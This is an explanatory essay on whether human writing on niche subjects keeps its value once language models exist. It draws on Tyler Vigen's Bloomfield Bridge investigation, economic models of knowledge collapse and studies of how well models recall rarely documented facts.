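# Whether human writing keeps its value when language models can write about niche subjects

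## What it means for writing to have value

Language models are programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, they have made competent essays nearly free on almost any subject, including subjects that only a few people have written about. Human writing already had value because readers learned from it or enjoyed it, writers sold it, and other people built on it. It is now also valuable to AI companies, which train their models on it. Cheap machine text does not affect all these kinds of value in the same way, so whether human writing keeps its value depends on which kind is meant.

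A footbridge over Interstate 494, just west of the Minneapolis airport, makes a good test case. It connects a Taco Bell to an industrial supplier, and in the summer of 2023 Tyler Vigen, a management consultant who lived nearby, could find nothing online to explain why anyone had built it. *The Mystery of the Bloomfield Bridge* describes in about 6,000 words how he found out. He wrote to Minnesota's transport department, which sent him the engineering drawings, but when he looked up the people who had signed them, he found only obituaries. A 1954 map showed a Catholic school, Assumption, just north of the bridge site. A former pupil told him that children had used the bridge to get there, and that she strongly suspected the school was the reason for it. He searched boxes of highway records in the state archive, then flew to Kansas City to look for the federal project file, which was missing.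 He also scanned aerial photographs of 300 miles of highway and counted 31 footbridges, 23 of which led to a church or a school.

Then a colleague who had run public works in Chicago told him to search for people in power instead of old documents. His first search for a former mayor's name turned up a 1955 newspaper report that the city of Richfield had asked for a footbridge "to serve Assumption school and church".

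A language model can summarize Vigen's post in a clear paragraph for anyone who asks. How much value the post itself still has depends on who is judging it.

### Four kinds of value

Writing can be useful to a reader, earn the writer money, give models material to train on or search, and add to what people collectively know. These kinds of value can rise and fall separately.

Someone who only wants to know why the bridge is there can save an hour by reading the model's paragraph and lose little, but someone who enjoys the search loses nearly everything. There were many such readers. The account fascinated thousands, according to the Star Tribune's *Is it really a bridge to nowhere?* (2023). Readers can also care who is speaking. In *Why Write?*, Card accepts that an adequate essay now takes far less to produce than it did, but points to a *New York Times* feature of July 2025 that reprinted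 the words of 48 judges on the Trump administration's actions. He argues that similar sentences from a language model would not have had the same significance.

Vigen had a job and published his post under a Creative Commons licence, so a retelling costs him no wages, but it could cost writers who live off their sites some of their income. Plagiarism Today's *ChatGPT Ignores Robots.txt, Rehashes My Column* (2025) describes how ChatGPT retold a specialist column's three stories in the same order and in new words, although the site had asked OpenAI's crawler to stay away. For one of the stories, ChatGPT cited the column as its only source. The column was itself a digest of other outlets' reporting, which it credited and ChatGPT did not. The column was useful to the model, but readers who already had the answer had less reason to visit the site. The case doesn't show how many visits the site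 lost. Writers can also lose money without being copied, because cheap substitutes can spread the same readers over many more titles, an effect known as market dilution.

Some writers now value language models' use of their work as an end in itself. In the essay *Writing Online*, the pseudonymous American writer Gwern says that much of the value of recent writing lies simply in getting things into language models, and that he would pay to have his site in the training data. A text could have this value even if no person read or bought it.

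Adding to shared knowledge is the hardest of the four to see from outside, because it can happen long after the writing is done. Around 1951, a ninth-grader named Howard Kyllo typed a school report on the history of Bloomington, the city south of the bridge. It earned him nothing and somehow ended up in the state historical society's stacks. Some seventy years later, Vigen learned from it why old maps label the spot "Bloomfield". The founders of the church had joined the names of Bloomington and Richfield to please parishioners from both. By contrast, a list of seven tips for first-time homebuyers can help its readers and bring in advertising money without adding to shared knowledge.

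Readers kept adding to Vigen's account after he published it. One found a bicycle ramp on the original plans that he had missed. A member of the local historical society recalled that mothers from the school had lobbied for the bridge, though nobody has found a document to prove it. These people wrote to Vigen because they had read his account. Someone who reads the story only in a model's answer is less likely to send him a correction, so even a retelling that serves readers well could slow the growth of the record.

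### How models learn from text and look things up

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." At first the model's predictions are close to random. The training software compares each prediction with the word the writer used, then adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, to make that word a little more likely next time. After this process is repeated over an enormous body of text, the model can continue almost any passage plausibly. OpenAI compares the model to a teacher who explains a subject without reciting the textbook. The comparison is fair for most output, but models can also reproduce some passages word for word, especially ones that appeared many times in the training data.

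Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone. A fact that appears in thousands of documents shifts the weights thousands of times, far more than a fact in one blog post, which hardly shifts them at all. The many facts that appear this rarely are called long-tail knowledge, and models answer questions about them less accurately. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text for the model Claude Opus 5, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The text came from web crawls, licensed collections, physical texts, users' chats and the output of other models. Vigen's 6,000 words would make up less than a billionth of it.

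An outsider cannot tell whether the post is in the training data at all. European law requires AI companies to publish summaries of that data, but AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an assessment of 80 of them, reports vague and incomplete information. Where human text is sparse, companies can also use synthetic data, meaning model-generated text.

Models can make up for weak memory with retrieval, which means fetching and reading documents before answering. Lewis and Perez (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined a trained model to a searchable index of Wikipedia, so that it wrote from relevant passages as well as its weights. Commercial systems now do something similar with the web. In an example from OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a researcher asks about cancer drugs aimed at a target called CCR8. ChatGPT rewrites the question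 as a search query, reviews the results, and then sends a narrower query about one particular drug. Google's version, called query fan-out, turns a question about a weedy lawn into separate searches on herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals, and prevention. Retrieval makes a great deal of difference for rare subjects, because a model can answer from a single good page even if that page left no trace in its weights.

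A site owner can decide separately whether to allow AI training and AI search. OpenAI uses one crawler, GPTBot, to gather training text and another, OAI-SearchBot, to find pages for search answers, and a site can refuse either. Google has begun testing a switch that keeps a site out of its AI answers, but sites that use it will get no traffic from those answers, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*.

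Both routes begin with something somebody wrote down. When Vigen searched the web for the project number on the bridge's plaque, he found nothing, and a model running the same search would have found nothing either.

### Niche subjects and thin coverage

A niche subject is one that few people write about and few documents cover. Coverage is thin when the public record has too few independent sources for anyone to learn the subject or check a claim about it. A small field may be niche and still have decent coverage if a dozen specialists write about it and correct one another. A rumour that a thousand websites copied from one press release has thin coverage because all those pages rely on a single source.

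The closest established idea is the data void. Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, applied the term to searches for which relevant material is scarce, absent or deeply problematic. They contrast "basketball", about which people have written a vast amount, with "underwater basket weaving". They focus on search terms, but the number of independent sources matters more for judging whether a text has value.

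Within a week of Vigen's post about the bridge, several news outlets had retold it, so a search now finds a small cluster of pages that agree. Axios' *Twin Cities consultant solves the "mystery" behind a 494 pedestrian bridge* (2023) uses "the Bloomfield Bridge" as the bridge's name, and MPR News' *How the Minnesota mystery of 'Bloomfield bridge' was solved* (2023) credits the church with the name. But Vigen had written that, as far as he knew, he was the only person who called it that. The mistake is small and easy to understand, given the church's part in naming the area. Still, a reader or a model that counted the pages would find what looks like independent agreement on a name that Vigen coined, and could discover the mistake only by going back to his post.

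Deliberate invention works the same way. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* is an interview with Thomas Germain, who posted an article on his little-visited personal site about technology journalists' skill at competitive hot dog eating, including an invented contest in South Dakota. AI search tools repeated it. Nobody else had written about this, so nothing contradicted him. Machine text can fill such gaps too. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT found to be sourcing data from AI-generated content* relays a *Guardian* report that GPT-5.2, an earlier ChatGPT model, sometimes drew on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI, for uncommon topics.

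### Restatement, reasoning and new observation

Vigen's post contains material of three sorts, and a model stands in a different relation to each.

Restatement passes on what is already in the public record. For example, a writer might explain that under the Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956, the federal government paid up to 90% of the cost of an interstate. A model could write that explanation without him.

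A writer can reason to a conclusion that the records support but don't state. An old photograph showed a thrift store beside the bridge, and Vigen wondered whether the store had asked for the bridge. A newspaper showed that the store's owners were still choosing a site in February 1959, but the bridge plans were approved in August 1958 and the site survey was stamped October 1955. The store therefore probably had nothing to do with the bridge.

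New observations add information to the record, such as the former pupil's memories or the fact that the project file was missing from the Kansas City boxes.

A rough way to tell reasoning from observation is to ask whether a patient person could have written the passage using only what was already published. The count of 31 footbridges is reasoning, since the aerial photographs already existed and the work lay in going through them. The pupil's memories are observation because they couldn't have been written that way. Paper documents complicate the test. Vigen could find no digital copy of an influential 1957 freeway report and had to read it at the historical society. A model has no access to a document like that, so a person who puts its contents online does the work of an observer.

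The sentence that settled the mystery was restatement, so value does not rise steadily from restatement to observation. The sentence had been in a searchable newspaper archive the whole time, and Vigen remarks that he could have solved the case from his couch. He had lacked the right search term, which he got from a conversation with someone who knew how cities decide to build things. A model with access to the archive might have tried the mayor's name on the first afternoon. It might also have written to the transport department, if someone had given it an email account. But it could not have run across the bridge as a child, so for that part of the story it would have had to wait for the pupil's answer, as Vigen did.

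Original analysis is writing that adds an observation, argument or judgement that the public record lacks, so it can rest on reasoning alone. Current advice to writers tends to favour observation. Niko McCarty, a science writer, concedes on the Asimov blog that most science coverage only recombines press releases and papers, and he urges writers who feel threatened to publish previously unpublished information instead. Google's guide for website owners makes much the same distinction, contrasting "commodity content", such as seven tips for homebuyers, with a first-hand account of waiving a house inspection and looking inside the sewer line. Google needs new first-hand pages for its own answers, so its advice is good evidence of what is useful to Google, but it doesn't establish whether readers or markets reward such writing.

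### What different kinds of evidence can establish

No single method measures all four values. Economists build models from assumptions about why people write and ask questions, then work out what follows. These models can show that a mechanism is coherent, for instance that people might stop adding to a shared collection of answers once a machine answers them privately, but not that this is happening or how fast.

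Tests of what language models know come closer to addressing a reader's practical question of whether an answer is right. But their results apply only to the models tested, which companies replace within months. A factual test also needs an answer key, so it can cover only what someone has already recorded, which excludes new observations.

Experiments with readers use two main designs. In a blind comparison, people judge texts without knowing who or what wrote them, so the author's name cannot affect their ratings. In the other design, readers get the same text but are told different things about its origin, which measures how much that information changes their ratings. Ratings from either design are weak evidence of accuracy, especially on a niche subject, where few readers could spot an error.

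Sales and traffic figures record what people did with their money and attention, but not why. Visits to a site may fall because of AI answers, because a search engine changed its layout or because the subject went out of fashion, and researchers need a comparison group that AI did not affect to tell these causes apart. A licence fee shows only what one buyer agreed to pay one seller, often for a large archive, and a court ruling settles only what the law allows on one set of facts. A blog post may have been useful to a model even if nobody paid for it, since the company may have been able to take it for free.

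Writers' accounts of why they write are the most direct evidence of their motives, but poor evidence of writing's effects. The sample is also skewed, because essays on why people still write leave out those who have stopped.

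## Economic models of who goes on producing knowledge

A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug gets a working program. Writing up the fix on a public forum would help many other programmers but bring the engineer very little. A good deal of shared knowledge is a by-product of people solving their own problems. If a language model fixes the bug first, the engineer learns less and has less to write up.

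*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model. Its central result is that AI advice can improve people's decisions today and still, under certain conditions, reduce the common stock of knowledge to zero.

### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

In the model, a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is what a whole community can use, such as how a disease works or what a bond is. Context-specific knowledge concerns a single case, such as one patient's symptoms or one investor's plans for retirement. The two are complements, so each is worth more when the other is present. Acemoglu and colleagues assume an extreme version of this, in which context-specific knowledge is worth nothing on its own. For example, a doctor who has recorded a patient's symptoms perfectly but doesn't know what causes them may be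 unable to treat the patient.

In each period, a new group of people inherits the community's general knowledge. Each person has to estimate both the general state of the world and their own circumstances, and does best when both estimates are close to the truth. They can make an effort to learn, and each extra unit of effort is harder than the last. Effort gives a person a private signal, which is information about their own circumstances. It also produces a "thin" public signal, which adds a little information about the general state of the world to the community's knowledge. One person's contribution is too small to affect their own results, so nobody makes an effort in order to add to the shared knowledge.

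In the model, AI advises people on their individual cases. In the basic version, it adds nothing to general knowledge and its accuracy is fixed. People have more reason to put effort into learning when there is more shared general knowledge, because they can do more with what they learn about their own case. They have less reason to do so when the AI's advice is more accurate, because it already gives them most of what they would have learned.

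The stock itself is a measure of how sure the community is about the general state of the world. In slightly simplified notation, it changes like this:

1/X′ = 1/(X + E) + D

Here X is the stock now and X′ is the stock in the next period. E is the public information that everyone's effort produces, and D is the amount the world drifts between periods, as new diseases and financial products appear. Since X measures certainty, 1/X measures uncertainty, which effort reduces and drift increases. If people stop learning, E is zero, and uncertainty grows by D every period until what the community once knew is useless.

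### When the stock runs out

Whether that happens depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls, which economists call the elasticity of effort. A 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by 10% if the elasticity is 1, and by about a third if it is 4.

The dividing line is an elasticity of 4. When the stock of general knowledge is very small, the effort needed to keep it from shrinking is proportional to the square of the stock, while the effort people choose is proportional to the stock raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, that power is greater than 2, so chosen effort falls faster than needed effort as the stock shrinks, and a small stock dwindles to nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues call this end point knowledge collapse. The AI's advice about each person's case is as accurate as before, but nobody has the general knowledge that would make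 it useful.

With an elasticity above 4, a community that starts with enough knowledge settles at a high level, while one that starts below a certain threshold eventually loses all its knowledge. More accurate AI raises the threshold. Past a critical accuracy, the high level disappears and every community's knowledge falls to zero, however much it started with. With an elasticity below 4, even a small stock of knowledge recovers to a stable level, although that level gets lower as AI advice gets better.

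Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. If the drift D is 0.1, a community with a stock of 2 needs an E of 0.5 to keep that stock constant, because 1/(2 + 0.5) + 0.1 = 0.5, the reciprocal of 2. If AI advice halves the effort people make at any given level of the stock, E drops to 0.25 and the stock falls from 2 to 1.84 after one period.

If people keep their effort at 0.25 from then on, the stock settles at about 1.46. If their elasticity is 1, they reduce their effort a little more as the stock shrinks, and the stock settles at about 1.4. At an elasticity of 6, each fall in the stock reduces their effort so much that the stock drops to 1.14 after ten periods and keeps falling toward zero. This calculation leaves out a smaller effect in the full model, which is that people who do less get slightly more from each extra bit of effort. To cause the initial halving of effort, AI has to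 lower the reward for effort by only 11% when the elasticity is 6, compared with 50% when it is 1.

### Better advice and better pooling

Welfare in the model first rises with the accuracy of AI advice and then falls. Early improvements help people a lot, but once advice is good, making it slightly better hardly changes anyone's decisions. Meanwhile, each further loss of general knowledge does more damage because less is left. People keep using the advice even after its accuracy passes the level at which welfare is highest, because each person still gains from it and their own share of the damage is too small to notice.

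Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider regulation that would make AI advice less accurate, after a temporary halt if the stock of knowledge is already too low. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the target as a "sweet spot". It would be difficult to aim for, because Acemoglu and colleagues' formulas for very large communities imply that, where the trap exists, the best accuracy is more than 80% of the accuracy at which collective knowledge collapses. A regulator who overshot the best accuracy by a quarter would therefore cause the collapse.

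Better pooling of knowledge has no such drawback. The model divides people into "islands" whose members share general knowledge only with each other. On a larger island, the same individual effort adds more to the stock of knowledge, which makes effort more worthwhile for the next group, who then add still more. Welfare rises, and the community can tolerate more accurate AI. The benefit grows slowly, though. On very large islands, each tenfold increase in size raises the tolerable accuracy by the same amount.

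An extension of the model allows for the possibility that AI also improves pooling, for instance by finding and combining scattered pages. The stock of knowledge still drains away as advice becomes more accurate, unless pooling improves fast enough.

### Who might keep the stock from running out

Social media posts soon turned this into a claim that AI is mathematically certain to destroy human knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that the paper does not show this. Collapse requires highly elastic effort, and nobody has measured the elasticity, which they expect to vary a great deal. Doctors and lawyers are unlikely to stop learning because a machine answers well, since they have licences, reputations and liability to consider.

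An elasticity above 4 is also a strong assumption compared with those in related work. Economists often assume that the cost of effort rises with its square, which gives an elasticity of exactly 1 and would rule out the trap. But they choose this form because it makes the algebra easy, so it is no better as evidence than the assumption it would replace.

Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI can produce general knowledge itself, and cite the protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for biology. The original paper partly covers this in another extension, where a steady inflow of machine-made knowledge keeps the stock above zero. The paper describes such an inflow as most plausible where a computer can check the answers, as in games and formal proofs.

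They also point out that AI can make it easier to turn private learning into public knowledge, for example by helping a clinician write up a difficult case for publication. This point is harder to answer. The engineer with the rare bug might never have written a forum post, but might approve one that a model had drafted. If that happened often enough, people could contribute more public knowledge even while learning less.

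In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins argues that the model leaves out the most important people. It contains only identical learners who each make one choice and are gone by the next period. Real communities also have older experts who mainly maintain knowledge and pass it on. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in anthropologists' accounts helped human groups survive by providing for the young after their own childbearing years. These experts don't learn to solve a problem of their own, so an AI that solves the problem gives them no reason to stop learning.

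Robbins is right that, mathematically, people who contribute whatever happens would keep the stock of knowledge from falling to zero, just as a steady inflow of machine-made knowledge does. But they would not necessarily restore what was lost. In the invented community with an elasticity of 6, suppose a few such people add 0.01 each period, a fiftieth of the original effort. The stock then settles at about 0.43, roughly a fifth of where it began. The anthropology also can't show that retired engineers or local historians will keep writing. Some of them write to be read, and they may be discouraged if their readers turn to AI.

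The economist Thiemo Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, worries instead that the model is too optimistic. He argues that markets already pay well for predictions about particular people and badly for checking, replication and public reasoning, so AI would speed up a decline that was already under way. He gives little evidence of how large that bias is.

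### How a good model can make human writing alike

None of this involves paying people for their writing. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an AI company buys text from the people who produce it. In the paper's model, many writers try to answer the same question. Each answer differs from the truth partly because of the writer's own errors, which effort reduces, and partly because of a slant that writers share to different degrees. Innovators have almost none of this slant, while imitators have a lot.

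As the only buyer, the company limits its purchases to keep the price down, so innovators make only about half the effort that would be best for society, while imitators in a crowded market make about 79%. Dai and colleagues call this gap the "originality penalty". The name is slightly misleading, because innovators are not necessarily paid at a lower rate. The gap arises because society would benefit from much more effort by innovators, whereas extra effort by imitators mostly repeats what others have already supplied.

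The "curse of precision" appears when the model runs over time. As the AI improves, imitators rely on it more, and their work increasingly shares the same slant. The AI then learns less from each new piece, so the company is willing to pay less. Because it pays everyone the same price, innovators also earn less, and those with better options may leave. If they all leave, the AI's accuracy reaches a limit that it cannot pass, however much imitative text is added. This could happen even while the company keeps buying new human writing.

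The result depends heavily on the single price. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the innovators would stay if the company could tell the two groups apart and pay them differently. They defend the single price by arguing that originality is hard to verify when companies buy text in bulk. They also assume that the company considers only immediate profit. They propose an intermediary that bargains for all the writers and rewards the original ones, but it would also have to recognise originality.

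A larger problem for this subject is that the writers in the model work only for the AI company's money, so they write nothing if the price is zero. Vigen spent months researching a footbridge without that payment. For writers like him, the price an AI company offers may matter much less than the model implies.

### When using AI is worth it for each person but not for all

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) models joint work without prices. Two people share the benefit of something they produce together, such as a report. Each can do their half by hand, use AI to do it with less effort, or do nothing. In the model, AI's work gets worse as more people use it. This represents model collapse, the loss of rare content and accuracy that laboratory studies have found in models trained repeatedly on the output of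 earlier models.

The paper sorts tasks by whether people would do them without AI and by how badly model collapse affects them. In its model, people do a task without AI only if the benefit is more than twice the cost of doing it by hand. For tasks that nobody would otherwise do, AI always raises welfare in the main analysis. The paper's example is automated transcription. For tasks that people would do anyway and that suffer only mild collapse, AI takes over completely, and the effect on welfare depends on whether the saving in effort exceeds the loss in quality.

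The troubling case is work that people would do even without AI and that suffers badly from collapse. The paper's examples are journalism, fiction and scientific research. Some people use AI, others go on working by hand, and welfare always ends up lower than if AI had never arrived. In the long run neither choice leaves people better off than the other, or they would keep switching. Those who work by hand bear the same cost as before, but their partner's half of the work is sometimes made with AI and is worse. This leaves them worse off than before, and the AI users do no better than they do, so everyone is worse off. With one set of values from the paper, half the population uses AI and welfare falls by a tenth.

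Habit can make this worse. People who get used to AI on dull tasks, where it helps, may start using it for everything, including tasks where it does harm.

The result is less general than the title suggests. The proof assumes that AI output is at best as good as human work and gets worse as more people use AI. The first assumption fails in fields where AI does better work than most people. AI companies can also limit the decline by filtering their training data. So far, models have kept improving while AI text has spread across the web, so any such decline has been smaller than the gains from other sources.

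### A market with no middle

*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models a market where buyers differ in how much they care about quality. AI can produce work very cheaply, but only up to a fixed level of quality. Only people can produce work above that level, and their costs rise steeply. In the model, the least skilled creators leave the market, the next group uses AI, and the most skilled continue to work without it.

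In the model, hardly anyone produces work that is only slightly better than AI's, because a writer at that level would have far higher costs than someone using AI, and readers would pay only a little more for the difference. This gap is called the "middle-class hollow". The model also includes the effort readers spend searching through large amounts of AI material. If that effort is great enough, more AI lowers total welfare even though prices fall.

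In their calculation, the share of consumers who buy anything rises from 14.4% to 48.2% after AI arrives, while the share who buy human work falls only from 14.4% to 12.8%. Most of the AI's customers had bought nothing before. The outcome for writers is much worse in their simulation over time, which starts with 50 human creators. Nearly all of them disappear for a while, and about 18% survive in the end.

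That 18% is not a forecast, because the authors used an automated search to find settings under which some people would survive, and penalised those that led to early extinction. They also assumed that AI's creative quality was 65% of the human level, based on their view of the market in late 2025. As models improve, that percentage should rise, and people would have to produce better work to stay ahead. The model is more useful for explaining why the middle might be a bad place to be than for predicting how many writers will be left.

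### Subjects with very few contributors

None of these four models deals with subjects that only a handful of people write about, so their implications for such subjects have to be inferred. In the first model, such a subject resembles a very small island. Losing half the contributors has the same effect on the stock of knowledge as halving everyone's effort, so a small subject should tip into decline sooner than a large one.

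On the other hand, the model's assumption that each person's contribution is negligible makes little sense when there are only five contributors. Each can see what would go unwritten if they stopped. They may also get something back, as Vigen did when readers sent him corrections and memories. The model leaves out both of these reasons to contribute.

The drift term, D, also matters. The reason for building a footbridge in the 1950s won't change, so D is close to zero. With no drift, the stock never shrinks in the equation, and at worst nobody adds to it. But the manual for an obscure piece of software that changes every few months will soon be wrong if its three regular contributors stop writing.

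*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) makes a similar distinction, using theories of how people learn from one another. Even in a world that stays the same, copying loses knowledge because copies are imperfect. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich used this idea to explain how small populations can lose complex skills. A larger population makes more attempts, so somebody is more likely to match or surpass the best practitioner. In a changing world, even perfect copies go out of date.

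Le treats models trained on other models' output as copiers. A fact survives if new human writing repeats it or if the copying preserves it, and new writing is less likely to include a rare fact than a common one. Facts about an old footbridge might therefore drop out of what models know, even if they seem safe from drift.

People can also respond to the state of the model. Le starts from Rogers' paradox, a 1988 result about populations in which some people work to find things out and others copy them without doing that work. Copying spreads until it brings no more benefit than finding out, at which point the population is no better off than if nobody had copied. In Le's version, people ask a model instead of copying a neighbour, and someone must still keep doing the work of learning. For a niche subject, that could be a single person, and finding out can take as much work as Vigen's search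 did. If most people with a question would rather accept an unreliable answer than do that work, the answer could stay unreliable for a long time.

In the market that Dai and colleagues describe, a lone specialist would count as an innovator, because nobody else's text could replace the specialist's. This should make the specialist's work valuable to an AI company. But the model doesn't account for how many people ask each question, and a company may pay very little for an irreplaceable answer that ten people a year want to read.

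In the welfare model of Baumann and colleagues, the effect of AI-made pages on a niche subject depends on whether people would write about it without AI. An accurate AI-made page about a minor bridge is a gain if nobody would ever have written one. But if enthusiasts already write about the subject, machine-made pages could do real harm, because it wouldn't take many to outnumber theirs. ChatGPT reportedly sometimes draws on an AI-written encyclopedia for uncommon topics, which is one way such text can end up back in answers.

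Zhang and Zhang's model ranks work by quality and does not distinguish between subjects, so its costly human segment does not imply that niche writing will survive. A niche writer would have a place at the top of that ranking only if enough readers wanted the work and could tell that it was better. On a thinly covered subject, the second condition may be harder to meet than the first, because readers have little to compare the work with.

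### What data could test

The elasticity of effort is the most important unknown. Kallel and El Louadi suggest following teams or firms that adopt AI at different times and counting what people contribute in public before and after. The main difficulty is that people may move their discussions to private chats or internal sites without learning any less. Falling contributions to Wikipedia and programmers' question sites are therefore consistent with the theory but don't confirm it. Even a clear result would show only the short-run response, while collapse depends on what people do over many years.

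Experiments can measure effort and learning more directly, though on a smaller scale. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students could earn lottery tickets both for the quality of their essays and for correct answers on a test. The paper's model distinguishes AI that helps a student understand the material from AI that writes the essay for the student. The model by Acemoglu and colleagues has only one kind of advice, which always discourages effort, so experiments like this could show how much real AI use fits their description.

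Robbins's objection would be fairly easy to check. If older experts behave differently, sites with long records of who wrote what should show veterans continuing to contribute after AI arrives while newcomers drop off. Researchers could also test the curse of precision by measuring whether writers' work on the same topic grows more alike as the models they use improve, and by checking whether licensing deals pay the same price for original and derivative text.

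Kallel and El Louadi write that the theory's most distinctive prediction is that AI advice will get worse as shared knowledge runs down. This is true of their own simplified version, but not of the basic model of Acemoglu and colleagues. In the basic model, the advice stays equally accurate while people lose the ability to use it, so finding in the proposed test that AI advice stayed good would not refute that model.

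A stronger objection is to the assumption that advice about a particular case is useless to someone without general knowledge. If that were true, beginners should gain least from AI, but in a field study of customer-support staff that Kallel and El Louadi cite, less experienced workers gained the most. The AI may have advised them on each call and also taught them general knowledge about the job, which the basic model excludes.

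## What models know about rarely documented subjects

The economic models don't specify how much a language model has already learned about a subject. If a language model could explain an obscure footbridge or a little-used piece of software from memory, readers would lose less when the few specialists on that subject stopped writing. Researchers test this by asking models factual questions with search switched off, so the answers must come from knowledge stored in the models' parameters. Search makes a large difference. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a small model with search easily beat a larger one without it on short factual questions.

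### Counting the documents behind an answer

A model can answer "In what city was the poet Dante born?" from memory only if its training text connects Dante with Florence. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) took two large collections of questions, one from quizzes and one typed into Google by users. For each question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. They used software that recognises people, places and things to search 2.1 terabytes of text.

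Models did much better on quiz questions when more documents mentioned both the question's subject and its answer. BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, got 25% of questions right when about ten documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when ten thousand did.

When fewer than five documents mentioned both halves of the pair, accuracy had no relation to how often the training text mentioned either half alone. A model can therefore be trained on a great deal of text about Minneapolis without learning who asked for one of its footbridges.

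The count is rough. Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 of the documents and found that a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, and found that people who had the background text in front of them did best on the rarest questions. They then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice. Before the second run, they picked 100 questions at each level of documentation and deleted every document they had counted for them, about 30% of the training text. The second model did far worse than the first on questions that had originally had many documents. On questions with few, it did about as badly as the first model, which had learned little from those documents. The second model also had less training overall, which could explain a little of the drop,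 but the experiment is good evidence that the documents made the difference.

Kandpal and colleagues doubted that collecting more web text would help much, because the same facts were rare in all five training collections they compared. They also doubted that larger models would solve the problem. They extrapolated that a version of BLOOM would need more than a quintillion parameters, nearly six million times as many as it had, to match people on rare facts. Later results suggest that this forecast was too pessimistic, at least for facts on Wikipedia.

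### Facts that models store but can't recall

A model can get a question wrong because it never learned the fact, or because it learned it but can't recall it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these failures using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

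They call a fact "encoded" if the model can reproduce it in something like its original setting. For example, they show the model the opening of the article about the band, cut off just before Paterson's name, and see whether it supplies the name. They also end the same passage with a direct question. The fact counts as encoded if the model passes either test.

Calderon and colleagues call a fact "known" if the model can answer four questions about it without the passage. The answer to two of the questions, which are worded differently, is the bassist, and the answer to the other two is the band he helped to form. The researchers ask the model each question eight times and count it as passed if more than half of the gradable answers are right.

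The strongest models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Yet they could not recall roughly 25–33% of them without "thinking", which means writing out intermediate text before answering. Even with thinking, they could not recall 11–12%.

Recall was much worse for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

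| | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 83.4% | 95.9% |

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most a fifth of the facts they had not encoded. None of the questions needs several steps of reasoning, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has already encoded. For instance, a model asked where the band Oasis first played might write down facts about the band's early days in Manchester, which could help it recall the name of the club.

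Other experiments have elicited facts that models fail to recall when asked ordinary questions. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026), models recalled more when researchers prompted them through other languages, with no change to their weights. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026), some models recalled facts better before they were trained to follow instructions than after.

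The gap between encoded and known facts comes partly from the definitions. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tests, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four tests for knowledge. People usually ask a question in only one direction. On questions that followed the article's order, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, so an ordinary reader would see fewer failures than the headline figure implies.

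### Below the level of Wikipedia

Some facts are less well documented than those with a Wikipedia page. Calderon and colleagues describe the facts in their study as "relatively prominent", and they chose Wikipedia partly because AI companies are likely to favour it in training. They also dropped a fact if a web search gave several answers to any question about it. This made the answers easier to grade, but it removed facts on which sources disagree.

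*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can recall each verified account of a rare fact when the accounts disagree. The test's questions come from text that filters normally remove before training. This filtering also matters for niche writing, because a model can't learn from a page that was left out of its training data.

*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested what models learn from a single mention. It used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public, and asked them multiple-choice questions about things named exactly once in that text. The models got 54–68% right, depending on their size, compared with 87–92% for things named often. Random guessing would get 25%.

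Models do seem to learn something from a single mention, but probably less than those scores imply. The same models got 33–44% right on questions about events after their training, where they could only make an educated guess from the options, so some of their right answers about rare things were probably good guesses too. Picking an answer from a list is also easier than producing it unaided, which someone writing about the subject would need to do.

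### Facts that can't be worked out

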